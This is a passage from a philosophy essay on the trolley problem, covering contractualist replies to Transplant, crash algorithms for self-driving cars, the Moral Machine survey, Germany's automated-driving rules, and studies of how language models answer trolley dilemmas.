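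One reply is that the odds in Transplant would not be equal. Healthy people often know that they are healthy, and would vote against a scheme that was more likely to take their organs than to give them new ones. The scheme might also frighten people away from hospitals and cause as many deaths as it prevented. These are good reasons not to set one up, but they no longer apply if we stipulate that the odds are equal and that nobody stays away. The point about unequal odds would also undermine the argument about trolleys if the same man always worked on the side track.

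A consequentialist can accept that the surgeon may operate when the stipulations hold. This conclusion is less shocking if the six people have really signed an agreement, because the harm-avoidance rule protects only those who have not agreed. But in Thomson's story the young man has signed nothing and has just refused. Even if he would have agreed had someone asked him earlier, he did not actually agree.

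T. M. Scanlon denies that a rule is justified just because a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose it. In an early paper that Fried quotes, he argued that people who do extremely badly under such a rule may reasonably reject it when some other rule would leave nobody so badly off. The man on the side track cannot use this objection against turning the trolley, since the alternative leaves five people just as badly off as he is. The young man in Transplant cannot use it either, for the same reason.

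Kamm uses two ambulance cases to show that advance agreement has limits. In the first, a town lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. Kamm thinks this is permissible, because people often take small risks to improve their overall chances of survival. In the second, the town also makes it impossible for the driver to brake for a pedestrian when five patients inside would die as a result. This arrangement still improves people's overall chances, but Kamm thinks it is wrong, because it deliberately imposes death on a pedestrian at a time when the risk can no longer be in her interest. James Lenman makes the more general claim that a policy is plausibly unacceptable unless it is acceptable to every person at every time.

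This rules out Transplant, since the young man has good reason to object once the surgeon picks up the knife. But the workman has just as much reason to object once the bystander reaches for the switch, and so do the five on the main track if he leaves it alone. If everyone who is about to lose has a veto, no policy is acceptable, a result the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". Fried adds that the same person accepts a rule before the draw and rejects it afterwards, so we need a further argument to show which of her judgments should count.

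Kamm can avoid gridlock because she bases the permission to turn the trolley on how the man dies, not on anything he would have agreed to. Someone who already has a principle that allows turning the trolley and forbids cutting people up can use the equal odds to show the man on the side track that the rule was fair to him. Without such a principle, the equal odds give no reason to treat the two acts differently.

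## Should machines be programmed from trolley cases?

People who program self-driving cars have to choose a rule before anyone knows whom it will affect. If a human driver swerves into a cyclist to avoid a lorry, we can blame panic. A self-driving car that does the same is following instructions that somebody had time to think about, and thousands of other cars may be running the same software.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a case that looks like a trolley problem. A self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for them. A head-on crash would kill all five. The car could avoid the crash by swerving onto the pavement, but it would kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers can't take over, because people need too long to turn their attention to the road.

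Trolley theories would give a programmer several different answers. The minimising rule requires the car to swerve, and the harm-avoidance rule forbids it. The doctrine of double effect may permit swerving, since the pedestrian's death would be a side effect. Thomson's 1985 exemption does not cover it, because the swerving car is a new threat to a pedestrian whom the truck did not endanger. Kamm's principle probably permits it, since the situation resembles the version of her turntable case in which the five crush a bystander as they swing clear.

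The case changes if the car's own brakes have failed and it is heading for five people on a crossing. As in Driver, it will then run somebody over whether it swerves or not, so the harm-avoidance rule doesn't determine whether it should swerve.

### Forty million answers

The largest survey of such cases comes from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016 and also collected verdicts on Bystander, Loop and Footbridge. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session, each with two pictures of an unavoidable crash. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The pictures varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and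 whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

The researchers measured each preference by how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. For young over old, the difference in probability was 0.49. Because one of the two groups always survives, this means people spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

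People had only a slight preference for the car to stay on course. The harm-avoidance rule doesn't settle which group should die when the brakes fail, so this result isn't evidence against it. Nyholm (2023) reports a similar complaint from Kamm in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Philosophers designed the trolley cases to find out when a bystander may kill some innocent people to save others, and many of the car cases are not about that question.

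The preferences varied in strength between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

Even a representative survey of preferences would not show what is right. Visitors were more likely to spare executives than homeless people, but that is a poor reason to program cars to do the same. Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow the majority. They argue that officials should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to use cars whose rules they reject, and any gain in safety would then be lost. This is a good reason to find out which rules people will tolerate, but it would hold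 even if their preferences were mere prejudice. The philosopher John Harris objected that decisions about life and death should come from slow moral and legal deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons.

The survey may also have misrepresented what people want. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because the format made visitors choose one group or the other. When people could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, most chose that.

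People's answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car. In earlier work, the Moral Machine team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm but wanted their own to protect whoever was inside. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. This policy might have pleased buyers, but his statement caused an outcry and he withdrew it. Surveys can measure both attitudes, but manufacturers can't use them to determine which attitude they should act on.

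### Is a crash like a trolley case?

Nyholm and Smids think the resemblance is superficial, partly because a car's software can only estimate the weight of the truck's load and the chances that the truck driver will brake at the last moment or that the pedestrian will jump aside. Many people who would refuse to save five passengers if it meant certain death for the pedestrian might accept a 1% risk of killing him.

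A program also distributes risk when nobody is about to crash. If it keeps a car further from lorries and therefore closer to cyclists, it shifts a small risk from the passengers to the cyclists on every journey. Over millions of journeys, this could affect more people than any rule for emergencies.

The bystander also decides alone and on the spot, knowing only a few stipulated facts. Manufacturers, engineers, lawyers and the public have to agree on a car's program in advance. They may consider anything they think relevant, and they can revise the program after a crash.

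People who program machines can't set aside moral and legal responsibility, as teachers usually do when a student asks whether the bystander would go to prison. The people in danger also may not be equally innocent. Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen think someone whose recklessness caused the danger may have to bear more of the risk.

The early trolley papers are more useful here than Nyholm and Smids suggest. Thomson's cases of the convalescents and the trespassing schoolboy were about who had a claim to be spared. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, draw on her work and Foot's to distinguish people involved in a traffic situation from those who are not. Another motorist is involved, while someone sitting outside a café probably isn't. Hübner and White consider this distinction a better basis for programming than harm minimisation alone, though exactly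 who counts as involved is hard to say.

Self-driving cars also raise a question about who does the harm. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* begins with a trolley taking an injured passenger to hospital when the driver sees someone trapped on the track. The passenger will die if the trolley stops, but the driver must stop, because driving on would kill one person to save another. A second version, based on a case of Kamm's, replaces the trolley with a self-driving car, which has no driver to do the killing. It is still hardly acceptable for the car to carry on, because somebody programmed it to run a person over in these circumstances, and that seems much closer to killing that person than to letting the passenger die.

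Defenders of the comparison reply that a difference matters only if it affects the conclusion. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that critics must identify which differences prevent us from drawing conclusions about crashes, not just complain that trolley cases are unrealistic. Geoff Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which physicists find useful although no real gas obeys it exactly.

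The philosopher Peter Königs agrees that a principle that solved the trolley problem would probably also apply on the road, but he doubts that anyone will find one. Because so many attempts have failed, he thinks our verdicts probably depend on morally arbitrary features. He concludes that we should also distrust our reactions to particular crashes, including the millions the Moral Machine collected. He would start from more general judgements, for example that it is better to kill fewer people, and that motorists must not shift their risks onto pedestrians and cyclists.

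But these two judgements already conflict in the case of the truck, where swerving would kill fewer people by shifting the danger onto a pedestrian. They closely resemble the minimising rule and the harm-avoidance rule, so making our judgements more general does not remove the contradiction. Programmers would still need a way to decide which judgement to follow.

### Do such choices arise?

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever make this kind of choice. He argues that if it is going too fast to avoid a crash, it is also going too fast to select its victims. Rebecca Davnall argues that a car in working order should brake as hard as it can when someone is within its stopping distance, because this is always safer than swerving.

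A simple calculation shows how much braking can achieve. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Its speed *v* when it reaches him is given by

*v*² = 13.9² − 2 × 8 × 10 ≈ 33

so *v* is about 5.7 metres per second, or 21 km/h. A human driver who took a second to react would travel almost 14 metres before touching the brake, and would hit him at full speed. Steering uses some of the grip that the tyres need for braking, so a car that swerves will usually hit whatever is in its new path at a higher speed.

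Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also argues that cars should brake by default and not take evasive action. He is replying to Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who devised a counterpart to Footbridge for self-driving cars. In their case, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small self-driving car, with one passenger, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong, although they would allow a car to swerve to save a larger group. They admit that no explanation of the difference has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer points out that we could instead give up the view that redirecting a vehicle is permissible, as Thomson did for the bystander.

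Braking in lane is a moral choice even if an engineer chooses it only because it is simple and predictable, since it affects who is likely to die. In the truck case, it protects the pedestrian and leaves the five passengers in danger, as the harm-avoidance rule would. Braking is also easier to defend than swerving when the estimates are poor, because swerving may kill the pedestrian to avoid a collision that the passengers would have survived.

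The best-known fatal crashes involved no choice between victims, so better rules about whom to spare would not have prevented the deaths. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a white truck that its sensors failed to distinguish from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. US investigators found that its system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

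We can't tell from these crashes how often a choice between victims will arise. Paulo and Kirchmair found little data from real situations, partly because current systems operate only in relatively simple conditions. Awad and colleagues note that we don't know how often human drivers face such choices either, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed they had a choice. Such choices may be rare, but when one arises, the car's program will determine what it does, even if its programmers never considered the question.

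### The German rules

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property. When an accident is unavoidable, they forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and forbid setting one victim off against another. But under the rules, it may be justifiable to program cars in general to reduce the number of people injured. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

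The commission relied on the argument from rules chosen in advance. Before anyone can tell who the victims will be, a general program can lower the risk for every road user, so the commission could allow programs that reduce the number of victims while still forbidding trades between them. This would let a manufacturer choose the software that injures the fewest people overall, but not let the car kill a particular uninvolved person to save others. If the pedestrian on the pavement counts as uninvolved, the car may not swerve into him, even to save five.

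The ban on distinguishing by age goes against one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues warned that officials who adopted it would have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car killed a child. But they did not say the ban was wrong.

Germany wrote part of this into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill that became the Autonomous Driving Act, proposed moving driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. The Act requires these vehicles to have a system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The Act leaves open whether the system may consider the number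 of lives at risk, which is the question on which the two rules disagree.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, later set detailed requirements for approving and operating autonomous vehicles. A law of 12 May 2026 amended it. Separate rules govern compensation. A 2026 overview by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the German parliament's research service, describes the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper, who must pay for harm the vehicle causes even if he was not at fault. A victim can therefore receive compensation without proving that the programmers made the wrong choice.

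### Asking a language model

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also tested 14 language models on 27 trolley scenarios from a popular website, some of them absurd, framing each in terms of ten moral outlooks such as utilitarianism, deontology and family loyalty. All the models favoured turning the trolley from five people onto one, as did 73% of the website's voters. All of them also favoured sacrificing "yourself" to save five, which only 38% of voters chose, though a model has no life to lose. Answers varied considerably with the moral outlook in the prompt, so a single prompt doesn't reliably show how a model will answer in general. The prompts also demanded a yes or a no, which leaves the study open to Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine.

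Testing a language model alone may not show how several copies of it will answer together. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated dilemmas alone, and then copies of the same model discussed them in twos or threes. After discussion, the ratings were more favourable to harming one person directly for the benefit of others, but ratings of indirect harm, such as throwing a switch, did not change significantly. Human groups also become more willing to accept such sacrifices, which an earlier study attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the models, the shift went with less sensitivity to moral norms or with greater impartiality.

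A model's advice can also change the views of the people who consult it, as Lyu and colleagues found with their two chatbots. Over the next two weeks, the shift towards moral rules partly faded, while the shift towards consequences did not weaken significantly. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's arguments. But in the second experiment, the conversations also affected participants' judgements of social and political policies, which is harder to explain by memory of the dilemmas.
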